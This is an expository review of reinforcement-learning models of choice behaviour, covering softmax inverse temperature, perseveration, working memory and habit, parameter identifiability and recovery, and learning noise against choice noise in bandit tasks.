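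In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks with very few units to eight data sets. These networks predicted choices better than every classical model with the same number of changing internal variables, though Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the improvements as numerically modest. One to four units were enough for monkeys, rats and mice choosing between two options for all-or-nothing rewards. Human data needed 5 to 20 units, which Ji-An and colleagues attribute partly to the more complex tasks. Because the tasks differ, these results don't show that people are less random than rats.

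They also checked that the networks' better predictions weren't due to flexibility alone. When they fitted the networks to simulated learners that followed a simple rule, the networks predicted as well as the true rule. If a network predicts real data better than a simple rule does, that therefore suggests the rule is wrong.

This kind of test could in principle show whether a particular person is hard to predict because her choices are noisy or because the model is wrong for her. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) use networks for this purpose in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*. But Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before their networks outperformed the classical models, and human participants usually provide 150 to 300. Training a large network on all subjects, and then a tiny one to imitate its predictions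 for a single subject, cut the requirement to 350 trials in one mouse task. However, the predictions for that subject then depend partly on what the large network learned from the others.

### Repeating earlier choices

The simplest missing process is perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their outcomes. Researchers add it inside the softmax:

P(k) = exp(β[Q(k) + C(k)]) / Σ exp(β[Q(i) + C(i)])

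In the basic version, C(k) is a constant c for the most recently chosen option and zero for the others. A positive c favours repeating and a negative c favours switching. If β is 5 and c is 0.2, βc is 1, so the odds of choosing the same option again are 2.7 times what they would be based on the values alone.

A choice kernel extends this to earlier choices. After each choice between two options, C moves a fixed fraction of the way towards c for the chosen option and towards −c for the other, so a long run of the same choice builds a stronger habit than a single choice. Tuzsus and colleagues found signs of this influence from earlier choices in the 31 men they studied.

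The improvement in fit can be large. In the two-armed data of Zid and colleagues, adding two parameters for past choices raised the average likelihood of the delta rule with softmax from 0.726 to 0.743 (recalculated from the AIC scores). *Touchscreen Response Precision Is Sensitive to the Explore/Exploit Trade-off* (Mueller, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this type for mice, with four parameters: learning rate, decision noise, choice bias and stickiness. The group had earlier compared several models on the same 32 animals, and this one fitted best.

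The usual equations describe repetition badly. Eckstein and colleagues' participants chose the same arm 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 1.3 for random choice and 4.5 for simulations of the hybrid with the softmax model's structure. Participants also tried all four arms in succession more often than the simulations did, with an average of 5.4 such sweeps against 2.7. A softmax model treats a sweep as three or four poor choices, which lowers the fitted β, even though anyone who notices the sweep starting can predict the next choice.

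Two of Kasenberg and colleagues' programs also reset an arm's repetition bonus to zero as soon as the participant chose something else, whereas a standard kernel lets it fade gradually. This implies that a single different choice wipes out the habit built up by a long run, and the human data confirmed this.

### Working memory and habit

In 2012 Anne Collins and Michael Frank introduced a task that separates working memory from slower learning. The participant sees one picture at a time and learns which of three buttons is correct for it. A block contains between two and six pictures. With two, people can simply remember the right answers and they perform almost perfectly, but with six they improve slowly. The model mixes two processes:

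P(k) = w × P(memory) + (1 − w) × P(slow learning)

Each term on the right is the probability of choosing button k under one process. The memory process has an α of 1, so it stores the latest outcome at once, but its contents decay, and its weight w falls as the number of pictures grows. The slow process is the ordinary delta rule. A single delta rule with one β cannot represent the effect of the number of pictures. When it is fitted to the data, fast memorising may appear as a high learning rate and forgetting under load as noise.

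Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, returned to this task and questioned the slow process as well. Each picture has two wrong buttons. If the slow process learns from prediction errors, participants who make a mistake should tend to avoid the wrong button they have tried more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the avoidance disappeared in four of the five data sets that had blocks of that size, and late in learning, people in two data sets favoured the wrong button they had tried more often. Noise can't explain this, because enough noise to hide the avoidance would have made people much less accurate than they were.

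The model that fitted best replaced the delta rule with

W(k) = W(k) + α(1 − W(k))

where W is the strength of the link between a picture and a button. The link grows whenever the participant presses that button, whether or not she was right (although α can be smaller after an error). This is perseveration tied to a particular picture, or a habit. It had the lowest average AIC in all six data sets with reliable feedback, and a seventh with unreliable feedback gave the same result. The seven sets cover 594 people.

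The habit process alone would never lead to the right button. Working memory guides the early choices towards it, and the habit process then strengthens whichever choices the participant makes. When Collins simulated this mixture in an ordinary two-armed bandit task, its choices resembled those of a standard reward learner. A delta rule with softmax can therefore fit bandit choices well even if the participants are not averaging rewards.

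Human choices in the four-armed task also support a role for memory. People were more likely to repeat an arm if its payoff had just gone up. For a given latest payoff, the delta rule predicts the opposite, because a higher earlier payoff raises the running average. Eckstein and colleagues' hybrid with memory reproduced the human pattern. Kasenberg and colleagues found that their programs did no worse if each new reward replaced the chosen arm's value. Both groups' data come from the same task, so their agreement isn't an independent replication.

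### Good and bad outcomes

Many models use two learning rates, one for positive prediction errors and one for negative ones:

Q(new) = Q + α₊(r − Q) if r is above Q, and Q + α₋(r − Q) if it is below

If α₊ is larger than α₋, values settle above the true payout rates. With an α₊ of 0.4 and an α₋ of 0.1, arms that pay 80% and 20% of the time end up with average values of about 0.94 and 0.50. The difference is 0.44, whereas a single learning rate would give 0.6. If the participant's true β is 5, fitting a single-rate model will therefore give an estimate near 3.7. For arms that pay 40% and 10% of the time, the learned difference is 0.42 instead of 0.3, so the estimate rises to about 7.

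Eckstein and colleagues' results suggest that using two learning rates would improve prediction little in their task. The first hybrid in their table could learn any rule for combining an arm's old value with the new reward, including every pair of α₊ and α₋. It scored 60.8%, not significantly different from the best softmax model's 60.6%. Allowing α to change with the size of recent prediction errors helped slightly but left most of the gap.

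Collins points out that unequal learning rates can also be an artefact of the model. Someone who repeats choices out of habit keeps making the same choice after a loss, and a model without perseveration can only fit this with a low α₋. In Collins's own data, setting α₋ to zero in the slow process brought the model's learning curves closer to the real ones but did not reproduce the pattern of repeated mistakes.

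### Changing states and changing temperatures

A participant may also stop paying attention for a while. The usual correction is a lapse rate λ:

P(k) = (1 − λ) × softmax probability + λ/K

where K is the number of options. Even a small λ matters when the true β is high. With payout rates of 0.8 and 0.2 and a β of 10, pressing at random on 10% of trials lowers the share of better choices from 99.8% to 94.8%, and a model without lapses estimates β at 4.8.

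The lapse rate is the same on every trial, but attention probably comes and goes in stretches. A hidden Markov model can represent this, because each choice depends on an unseen state that usually carries over to the next trial. Mueller and colleagues used one to divide their mice's choices into three states: exploiting the left side, exploiting the right side, and exploring. A mouse had to pass through the exploring state to switch from exploiting one side to exploiting the other. A model with a fixed β treats an exploring mouse's choices as noise, even though the mouse isn't disengaged.

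The mice responded on a touchscreen, and the model did not use the touch positions, so these positions gave a separate check on the states. Successive touches landed closer together when the mice were exploiting than when they were exploring. This suggests that the states are real, although long runs of the same movement may become more precise through repetition alone.

Other models let β change. Suppose β is 2 on half the trials and 8 on the rest, and the values differ by 0.4. A fixed-β model will estimate 3.9, below the true average of 5. In *DynamicRL* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2025), networks set α, β and the perseveration bonus afresh on every trial, and the ordinary delta rule and softmax used these values. Across eight human and mouse data sets, this predicted choices better than fixed parameters did (a standardised difference of 0.43) and almost as well as an unrestricted network,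 which did better by 0.09. In long games of the horizon task, β and perseveration rose over the six free choices while α fell. In several tasks, the parameters varied more between blocks for the same person than between people.

The hybrid with memory behaved similarly. Its memory mainly controlled how strongly values responded to rewards, which plays the same role as β. This sensitivity rose a little after large rewards and fell after small ones. Some of Kasenberg and colleagues' programs also adjust the softmax temperature during a session. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, instead train a network on artificial learners to recognise changing parameters. Xiong and colleagues warn that this may work poorly if real people differ from the artificial learners.

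A β that can change on every trial can also absorb the effects of other processes missing from the model. Xiong and colleagues kept reward history out of the perseveration bonus so that the bonus couldn't capture effects meant for α and β. Their β depends on both past rewards and past choices, so an increase in β could still reflect some habit or memory that the model lacks.

### Prediction without explanation

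A network that predicts choices well may have captured a regularity without identifying its cause. *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) suggests that a network beat the baseline models partly because it could track long sequences of events, in which people tend to see patterns even when the events are random. But the better score doesn't show whether a participant remembers those events, follows a routine, or prefers certain keys. Kasenberg and colleagues had the same problem with their own programs, which at first seemed to update the chosen arm's value gradually. When they removed parts of the code, they found that overwriting the value predicted choices about as well, even though it implies a very different account of learning.

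Under the overwriting account, earlier rewards from the current arm no longer affect its own value but still raise the values of the others, so they should make switching more likely. Kasenberg and colleagues tested this new prediction in the human data and found the effect. Ji-An and colleagues turned a pattern in one of their networks into an explicit rule for one monkey's choices, in which the value of the chosen option drifts towards the value of the other after an unrewarded choice. A softmax model with this rule predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network.

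None of this counts against the exponential formula, because the networks also produce their probabilities with softmax, and softmax can produce any set of probabilities above zero if its inputs are free to vary. The networks' advantage comes from the inputs they give softmax, and β only has meaning relative to those inputs.

The networks also don't show how much randomness is left. Eckstein and colleagues found that their network's lead kept growing with more training data, so its 68.3% is a minimum for how predictable people's choices are. Part of the remainder may be random error in updating the values, which no amount of choice data would make predictable.

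## Can inverse temperature be separated from learning rate and reward scale?

Choice data can separate the inverse temperature β from the learning rate α only if participants experience enough of the right sequences of wins and losses, and in many experiments they do not. Even unlimited choice data cannot separate β from a parameter that scales the rewards. These problems matter most when researchers compare groups, because a difference in how people learn, or in how much they care about the reward, can appear in the estimates as a difference in decision noise.

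### Why the reward scale is arbitrary

Suppose an experimenter multiplies every reward by k, and the participant's starting values change by the same factor. The delta rule then gives

kQ + α(kr − kQ) = k[Q + α(r − Q)]

so every later value is also k times as large, and dividing β by k leaves every choice probability exactly as it was. A participant whose β is 3 when the rewards are in euros has a β of 0.03 when the same rewards are in cents.

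The same algebra applies if the participant scales rewards internally by a reward sensitivity ρ. If the values start at zero, they are all proportional to ρ, and choices depend only on the product βρ. A β of 6 with a ρ of 0.5 gives the same likelihood as a β of 3 with a ρ of 1, for any sequence of choices. Fitting both parameters will therefore return whichever pair the search happened to reach or the prior favours.

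Researchers therefore set one of the two to 1, as Zhu and colleagues do with β. This affects only the name of the remaining parameter, but a low ρ suggests indifference to reward, while a low β suggests erratic choice. Hitchcock, Radulescu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Potential of Computational Modeling in Clinical Science*, cite a large 2013 analysis by Huys and others in which depression and anhedonia (a loss of pleasure) were both associated with lower reward sensitivity. If a model has no separate β, choices alone can't rule out that such people value the rewards as much as anyone but choose less consistently.

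Adding a perseveration bonus c doesn't remove the problem. The softmax then uses β[ρQ + C], and dividing β by k while multiplying both ρ and c by k changes nothing. But the data do determine the ratio of ρ to c, which researchers can use to compare groups. If reward has a weaker effect (βρ) in one group but the previous choice has the same effect (βc) in both, a lower ρ is the simpler explanation, because a lower β would have weakened both effects. This argument only works if c is the same in the two groups.

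A starting value other than zero seems to break the equivalence. Suppose the program fixes both starting values at 0.5 and doesn't scale them by ρ. An untried arm then contributes 0.5β to the softmax, while an arm that always gives a reward contributes up to βρ, so β and ρ have different effects. However, the separate estimates then depend on how much reward the participant expects from an arm she has never tried. Few trials provide information about this, because the starting value loses a fraction α of its remaining influence each time she tries the arm.

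### How α and β trade off

Once the reward scale is fixed, α and β have different effects, but a single reward is not enough to separate them. Suppose arms A and B both start with a value of zero, and A gives a reward of 1 the first time a participant chooses it. The value of A is now α, so the log-odds of choosing A again (the logarithm of P(A)/P(B)) are αβ. The log-odds are therefore 1 for a participant with an α of 0.2 and a β of 5, and also for one with an α of 0.5 and a β of 2. Both choose A with probability 0.73, so their choices at these values cannot distinguish them, however many are recorded.

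After five rewards in a row, A's value is 1 − (1 − α)⁵, which is 0.67 for the slow learner and 0.97 for the fast one. Multiplying by β gives log-odds of 3.36 and 1.94, so the predicted probabilities of choosing A are now 0.97 and 0.87. The table gives this probability after several histories in which B was never played.

| Outcomes from A so far | α = 0.2, β = 5 | α = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.73 | 0.73 |
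| A win, then a loss | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Two wins | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Five wins | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Five wins, then a loss | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Five wins, then two losses | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The predictions differ most just after a long run of wins ends. Each loss cuts the fast learner's value for A by half but the slow learner's by only a fifth. If the slow learner's parameters are the true ones, each choice made after five wins and two losses favours them by 0.196 log-likelihood units on average, so about 15 such choices would make the data 20 times as likely under them as under the fast learner's parameters. After one win and one loss, the average is only 0.010, and reaching the same ratio would take about 300 choices. A reversal task helps to separate the parameters because the good arm suddenly starts to fail after a run of wins.

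Until the participant wins something, both values are zero and the model predicts 0.5 whatever α and β are, so those trials carry no information about either parameter. Reverdy and Leonard (2016), in *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions*, call a model identified if different parameter values always give different likelihoods, and point out that a model can fail this test because of the data alone. They also use softmax with the delta rule as an example. If a researcher knew the prediction error and the values before the latest outcome, he could estimate two weights as in an ordinary regression, β for the old values and αβ for the prediction error. Dividing the second weight by the first would give α. In practice, he has to calculate the old values and the prediction error from the α he is trying to estimate.

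In Zhu and colleagues' model, with β in place of their ρ, the latest reward has a weight of αβ in the log-odds and the one before it has a weight of αβ(1 − α). These weights apply to successive trials in their model and to successive plays of the same arm in the standard delta rule. The first weight gives the product of α and β, and the proportional drop from the first weight to the second gives α.

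If the first weight is exactly 1 and the second is 0.8, α is 0.2 and β is 5. But if the data only show that the second weight is between 0.7 and 0.9, β can be anywhere from 3.3 to 10, with α falling from 0.3 to 0.1 as β rises and their product staying at 1. The well-fitting pairs therefore form a long curved ridge on the likelihood surface. *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability* (Ballard and McClure, 2019) found that a range of parameter values fitted choices about equally well, greatly reducing statistical power, and proposed using response times as extra evidence.

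The ridge of α and β values that fit about equally well is longest for slow learners. When α is small, the value after n wins is close to nα, so the log-odds are close to nαβ and depend on the product of α and β. After five wins, a participant with an α of 0.05 and a β of 20 and a participant with an α of 0.02 and a β of 50 both choose A with probability 0.99.

### How well fitting recovers known parameters

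Parameter recovery measures the size of the problem. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, simulated 200 people learning whether to press a button or hold back in response to each of four cues. Each cue appeared 45 times, and the right response led to the better outcome 80% of the time. The model had α, β and two parameters for biases in pressing. They fitted the model by maximum likelihood, then replaced some of the choices with coin flips and fitted it again. The table gives the correlations between true and recovered values.

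| Choices replaced by coin flips | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Replacing five per cent of 180 choices with coin flips affects nine trials, and about half of the flips match the choice the simulated person had already made. Changing only four or five choices per person therefore lowered the correlation for β from 0.75 to 0.49. The fitted β is this sensitive because a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7, but one to which it gave 0.05 lowers it by 3.0. A few slips by a consistent chooser therefore reduce her fitted β sharply.

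Parameter recovery looks much better in simulations of the four-armed restless bandit with a Kalman filter, an uncertainty bonus and a repetition term. The correlations for β and the two other parameters were 0.82 to 0.87 with 100 trials, about 0.93 with 300, and 0.94 to 0.96 with 500. Even among the quarter of simulated people with the noisiest choices, the correlation for β was 0.94 with 300 trials.

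But those fits had no free learning rate that could trade off with β. The Kalman filter computes its own learning rate, and the fitting program supplied it with the true drift and noise of the payoffs. Attempts to estimate the drift and noise as well, for several participants at once, did not converge. The high correlations therefore show how well β can be recovered from choices when the researcher already knows how the participant learns, and researchers never know this about real participants.

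Models with a free α can also have good parameter recovery. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* tested learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 and β from 1 to 36, and reports good recovery of all parameters except when β was very low. Choices then hardly depend on the values, so they contain little information about how the values changed. In *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*, true and recovered values correlated above 0.55 for every parameter, and the recovered β correlated only weakly (−0.24) with the recovered learning rate for positive prediction errors. β may also trade off with perseveration, but *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* found no significant correlation between the two in people's estimates and recovered every parameter with a correlation of at least 0.75.

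These figures are hard to compare across studies because the correlation also depends on how widely the simulated parameters vary. A β of 2 is easy to tell from a β of 30, but Guo and colleagues drew most of their β values from a narrower range around 4.5. A study that simulates a wider range than its participants cover will overstate how well it recovers their parameters. There is also no agreed threshold for acceptable recovery. Guo and colleagues mention a proposed threshold of 0.7, but most parameters in their learning model fell below it even without random choices, so they accepted 0.5.

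Renaming β as reward sensitivity doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Across the several tasks and models in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, most parameters had good or excellent recovery. The exception was reward sensitivity in one model of a bias towards reward, which had a recovery correlation of about 0.46.

The lower the recovery correlation, the more participants a study needs to compare groups. If the correlation for α is 0.69, a true difference of half a standard deviation shrinks to about a third of a standard deviation in the estimates, and the study needs about twice as many participants to detect it as it would with perfect recovery. At 0.49, it needs about four times as many. This assumes that fitting adds only random error; a bias that differs between groups would be worse.

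### Reporting the product

Some researchers have given up on separating the two parameters. Hitchcock and colleagues analysed a task made up of short games. In each game, one of the options' several features determined the chance of reward. In one data set, 22 people played 500 trials each in games of 15 to 25 trials. In the other, 54 people played about 1,400 trials each in games of 30. The estimates of α and β were so highly correlated that Hitchcock and colleagues used the product αβ as a single parameter. The design probably contributed to the correlation, because learning started afresh with every game and so a large share of the choices came from early learning, where the product matters most.

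The product αβ is the amount by which the log-odds of choosing an option change for each unit of prediction error, or how strongly one outcome affects the next choice. It was only modestly correlated with the task's other measures, including accuracy. However, a difference in the product could come from learning, from choice or from both. For example, a drug that doubled α and halved β would not change it.

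A correlation between the estimates of α and β across real people could come from the fitting or from a real relationship, since people who learn slowly might also choose more consistently. To check whether the fitting produces a correlation, one can simulate people whose α and β are unrelated and see whether their estimates are correlated.

### Other remedies and their costs

Fixing α for everyone also removes the trade-off. In the experiment behind *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, outcomes followed fixed rules instead of chance. A response that had been rewarded would be rewarded again, so participants never saw the losses after wins that are so informative about α. The estimates of α and β were strongly anti-correlated, so the analysis set α to 0.06 for all participants and compared the models again at six values between 0.01 and 0.20. This restriction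 was reasonable for testing whether the same people relied more on their learned values in some blocks than in others, and α had no role in the blocks without feedback.

With α fixed, the correlations in the recovery test were all above 0.99. But that test assumes the fixed α is correct. If people's learning rates really differ, those differences will distort the estimates of other parameters, most likely β.

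A prior is a softer constraint, but when the likelihood has a ridge, it can still largely determine the estimates. If the data show only that αβ is about 1, a prior centred on a β of 5 leads to an α near 0.2, while one centred on a β of 2 leads to an α near 0.5. The fit is about equally good in both cases, and the researcher won't see the problem in the output unless she also checks the range of credible values.

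Hierarchical fitting avoids having to guess the prior. Pedersen and Frank (2020), in *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models*, note that it also makes learning and choice parameters easier to identify. According to *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, priors and hierarchical fitting both improved recovery in a reversal task. Recovery was adequate for β and the learning rate after losses, but results for the learning rate after gains remained weaker.

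The drawback of hierarchical fitting is that it pulls individual estimates towards the group average. If patients and controls share one group distribution, this shrinks the difference between them. If each group has its own, the estimates within a group vary less than the people do, and an ordinary t-test on those estimates overstates the evidence for a group difference. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* uses the same model with α and β to examine how far priors also affect apparent reliability.

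Adding trials improves parameter recovery without adding assumptions, but with diminishing returns. In the Kalman-filter simulations, going from 100 to 300 trials improved recovery far more than going from 300 to 500. Long sessions also tire people, making them less flexible and more likely to repeat choices, so later trials may not measure the same behaviour as early ones. Choosing more informative trials is therefore often better than adding more. An experimenter can schedule reversals after long runs of wins, or add choices without feedback after training, when α no longer affects the values. However, participants may start to expect reversals if they are frequent, and the delta rule cannot represent that expectation.

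Researchers can also reduce the influence of odd choices. When 5% of choices were coin flips in Guo and colleagues' simulations, adding a lapse rate raised the correlation for β from 0.49 to 0.53. Replacing the logarithm in the likelihood with a function that penalises confident misses less raised it to 0.65. When no choices were random, adding a lapse rate lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.67, because lapses and a low β can look alike. The replacement functions need a tuning constant that the researcher has to choose in advance. An extreme version, which scores the plain distance between prediction and choice, failed to recover β, with correlations close to zero.

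### When slow learning looks like noise

Suppose controls have an α of 0.4, patients have an α of 0.2, and both groups have a β of 3. The patients learn more slowly but choose no more noisily. A researcher fits both groups with α fixed at the controls' value of 0.4.

Suppose a patient's learning rate is 0.2, but the researcher's model sets it at 0.4. After her first win, the value of the arm is 0.2 and her log-odds of repeating the choice are 0.6, so her true β is 3. The model puts the arm's value at 0.4, so fitting her choices requires a β of 1.5, half the true figure. After five wins, it requires a β of 2.2. If the task consists of short blocks in which people mostly win, the paper will report that patients make noisier choices.

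The error can also make patients seem less noisy than controls. After five wins and two losses, a patient still values the arm at 0.43, but the model calculates that the losses have reduced the value to 0.33, so the fitted β is 3.9. Two laboratories could therefore find opposite effects on β in the same patients because their tasks had different mixtures of wins and losses. Estimating α freely avoids this bias, but with few trials or a strong prior, a patient's estimate can still move along the ridge from the true pair (0.2, 3) towards (0.4, 1.5).

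Holding β constant creates the reverse problem, because experimental conditions can change β. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, the fitted β was lower when wins or losses were noisier, but did not depend on how quickly the payoffs changed. A model with one β for all conditions would have to account for that drop in some other way, probably through α.

A real difference in learning can also go undetected. Guo and colleagues simulated two groups with different average learning rates and counted how often a t-test on the fitted values found the difference at p < 0.001. With averages of 0.5 and 0.66, maximum likelihood fits detected it in 93% of simulations. When 5% of choices were coin flips, they detected it in 9%, and adding a lapse rate raised this to 48%. The exact figures need caution because a larger difference was detected less often (4%), which one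 would not expect from random error alone.

Something similar seems to have happened in research on schizophrenia. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* fitted choices and response times together and found a lower learning rate in patients, which earlier models of choices alone had missed, even in the same data set. The joint model also predicted performance in a later test phase accurately, whereas the model of choices alone overestimated it. This is good evidence that the earlier fits missed a learning problem, though it doesn't show that they attributed it to decision noise.

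### The same correlation in other models

Trade-offs like the one between α and β also occur in other cognitive models. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that strong correlations between parameters are especially likely when a model combines a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. They found such correlations in leading models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. In their simulations, the correlations made it harder to detect group differences and to relate the parameters to other measures.

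In models of risky choice, the β that fits a person's choices depends on how the model converts money into subjective value. Prospect theory, the best-known of these models, often gives an amount x the subjective value xᵃ, where a sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. The values of €100 and €50 differ by 2.9 when a is 0.5 and by 16.9 when a is 0.8. A person with the higher a therefore needs a β nearly six times smaller to make the same choices between these two amounts. Only choices between other amounts can distinguish the two pairs of parameters.

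Random choices can sometimes make β harder to recover without doing the same to a value parameter. Guo and colleagues also simulated 60 choices between smaller amounts of money soon and larger amounts later. When none of the choices were coin flips, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.70 for the discount rate, which sets how much a delay reduces the value of money, and 0.77 for β. When 5% were coin flips, the correlation was 0.71 for the discount rate but only 0.37 for β. A few careless choices therefore made β hard to measure even in a task where the experimenter states the amounts and delays, so nobody has to learn them.

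Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that changing the error part of the model reduced these problems. One option is a constant error rate, as in the ε-greedy rule. Another is to let the value parameter vary randomly, which moves some of the randomness from the choice rule into the values.

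## Does randomness arise during learning or at the moment of choice?

Randomness probably arises both during learning and at the moment of choice. Softmax places all of it at the moment of choice and assumes that people update their values exactly. Models that also allow random errors in the updates fit human choices better in several bandit experiments, and in one experiment these errors explained most of the choices that looked irrational. A standard softmax fit cannot separate the two sources, because both lower the fitted β. The main doubt is whether the learning errors are truly random, and the available tests suggest that roughly two thirds of them are.

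### Errors that stay in the values

Learning noise is a random error in updating a value. It adds one term to the delta rule:

Q(new) = Q + α(r − Q) + ε

After each outcome, ε takes a new random value from a bell curve centred on zero. Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, set the standard deviation of this curve to a fixed fraction, ζ, of the size of the update:

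SD of ε = ζ × α|r − Q|

A larger prediction error therefore brings a larger random error, and an outcome that exactly meets expectations brings none. This follows Weber's law, the old finding that people's errors in judging a quantity grow in proportion to the quantity. (Lee and colleagues use a Kalman filter, so κ takes the place of α in both lines.)

Suppose a participant with an α of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.5 values an arm at 0.5. If the arm pays 1, an exact update would raise the value to 0.7, but the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the new value could easily be 0.6 or 0.8. If the arm pays 0.6, an exact update would raise the value to 0.54, and the standard deviation is only 0.02.

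Learning noise and softmax noise can produce nearly the same choice probabilities on a single trial. Suppose a participant always takes the arm with the higher stored value, but the difference between her stored values is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.34. She picks the better arm 72% of the time when the correct difference is 0.2, and 88% of the time when it is 0.4. Softmax with exact values and a β of 5 gives 73% and 88%. A researcher who looked only at these percentages would conclude that she chooses noisily, even though the noise is in her stored values.

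Successive trials can help distinguish learning noise from choice noise. Softmax noise is independent from trial to trial, so with a β of 5 and a constant difference of 0.2, the chance of picking the worse arm five times running is about 1 in 700. An error in a stored value persists across trials. Each time the participant plays the arm again, the error shrinks by a fraction α, so with an α of 0.4, 60% is left after one more play and 22% after three. If the participant stops playing the arm, the error stays the same under the standard delta rule. A single bad update can therefore produce a run of wrong choices. Learning noise also increases with surprise. Two participants with the same values and β should be equally erratic under softmax, but under learning noise the one who has just had a surprising payoff is less predictable.

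Researchers can't observe the random errors in learning, so they have to average over their possible values when fitting the model. The usual method simulates many copies of the participant, each with its own random errors. After each of the participant's real choices, the program keeps mostly the copies that gave that choice a high probability. The average probability across the copies gives the likelihood of the choice, and the remaining copies give an estimate of the random error on each trial.

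### When people see both payoffs

In 2019, Charles Findling, Valentin Wyart and others applied this approach to people playing a restless two-armed bandit. They wanted to explain non-greedy choices, in which a participant picks the arm with the lower estimated value. Researchers had usually attributed these choices to exploration. In the 2019 fits, more than half of them came from learning noise, so in most cases the participant had picked the arm that was better according to her own slightly wrong values.

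In the partial-feedback condition, participants saw only the payoff of the arm they chose. In the complete-feedback condition, they saw both payoffs, so choosing the worse arm could teach them nothing extra. Across 59 people in two experiments, explaining the choices under partial feedback required both learning noise and softmax. Under complete feedback, learning noise was still needed but softmax was not. A model with learning noise and purely greedy choice was favored by a Bayes factor (the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two models) of about 10¹⁶.

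That Bayes factor is less dramatic than it sounds. Greedy choice is softmax with an infinite β, so the factor mostly reflects a penalty for a parameter that did not improve the fit. It comes to about 0.6 log-likelihood units for each of the 59 people. If softmax noise came from finger slips or lapses of attention, it should have remained when people saw both payoffs. Its disappearance suggests that the noise β captured under partial feedback was mostly exploration.

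The researchers' parameter recovery test varied either ζ or β while holding all other parameters at the group average. They recovered both well over most of the range, but varying one parameter at a time cannot reveal a trade-off between two. The trade-off between α and β is a reason to check for others.

The 2019 work also looked for physical signs of learning noise. In brain scans, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, predicted how variable each learning step was, as did brief widening of the pupil. The brain activity was a response to the reward, which fits an error that occurs when people update their values rather than when they choose. The pupil result suggests that noradrenaline is involved, though only drug studies can test whether it causes the variability. Neither measure shows that the variability is random, since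 a systematic process missing from the model would also be reflected in brain activity.

### Stable and volatile payoffs

If randomness in learning and randomness in choice are separate, a change in the task should be able to move them in different directions. Lee and colleagues tested this online with two samples of 200 people, of whom 154 and 142 performed well enough to include. Everyone played two blocks of 80 trials in each of three conditions. In the reference condition, the two arms had fixed average payoffs for a short round, and then new arms replaced them. The stochastic condition was the same, except that each payoff was less informative about which arm was better. In the volatile condition, the averages drifted, and the better arm became the worse one every 8 to 24 trials. Lee and colleagues matched the stochastic and volatile conditions in difficulty for an ideal learner and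 told participants which kind of condition they were in.

People had a higher learning rate in the volatile condition, as they should when old payoffs go out of date. They also chose more variably, with a lower β, but their learning noise ζ was lower than in either of the other conditions. The stochastic condition had no detectable effect on any of the parameters. The second sample showed the same results.

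Differences between people also supported the separation. People with a lower β switched arms much more often (a rank correlation of 0.71 between 1/β and switching). Those with more learning noise were less accurate but switched slightly less often (−0.14), as one would expect if their mistakes persisted. The rise in 1/β from the reference to the volatile condition was unrelated to the fall in ζ. Lee and colleagues concluded from simulations with shuffled parameters that the fitting itself was not producing correlations.

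Because ζ measures random error relative to the size of the update, it can fall while the random error itself grows. Suppose α doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while ζ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. After a prediction error of 0.5, the standard deviation of the random error rises from 0.075 to 0.12. If the random error depended only on the prediction error and not on α, the fitted ζ would fall automatically whenever α rose. So "less imprecise learning" in the volatile condition doesn't necessarily mean that people made an extra effort to be accurate.

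Lee and colleagues then estimated how much each source of randomness reduced earnings. They simulated each participant's fitted model with and without the source and compared how much more the chosen arm earned than the other arm would have. Learning noise removed 11.8% of this excess in the stochastic condition and 12.5% in the volatile one, while softmax choice removed 4.1% and 4.4%.

A given amount of learning noise hurts performance more in the volatile condition, while a given β hurts it less. People adjusted both in the directions that would keep each loss constant across conditions. This is consistent with people tuning the two sources of randomness separately, although Lee and colleagues leave open whether people are aiming for a fixed loss.

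Other evidence on volatility, from models without learning noise, is mixed. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents, adults and a simulated optimal learner all had a lower β when the environment was volatile. But in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, the fitted β did not depend on volatility. In such models, β reflects variability in both choice and learning. If volatility makes choices more variable and learning relatively more precise, β could fall, rise or stay the same, depending on the task.

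### Is the noise random?

What is fitted as learning noise may instead be systematic behaviour that the model leaves out. The neural-network comparisons showed that a missing process can easily be mistaken for a low β. The problem may be worse for learning noise, because its effects persist across trials, as do those of many plausible missing processes. A habit of repeating choices, for example, also produces runs of wrong choices. So does a learning rate that changes from trial to trial, since every update that is larger or smaller than the model predicts looks like a random error.

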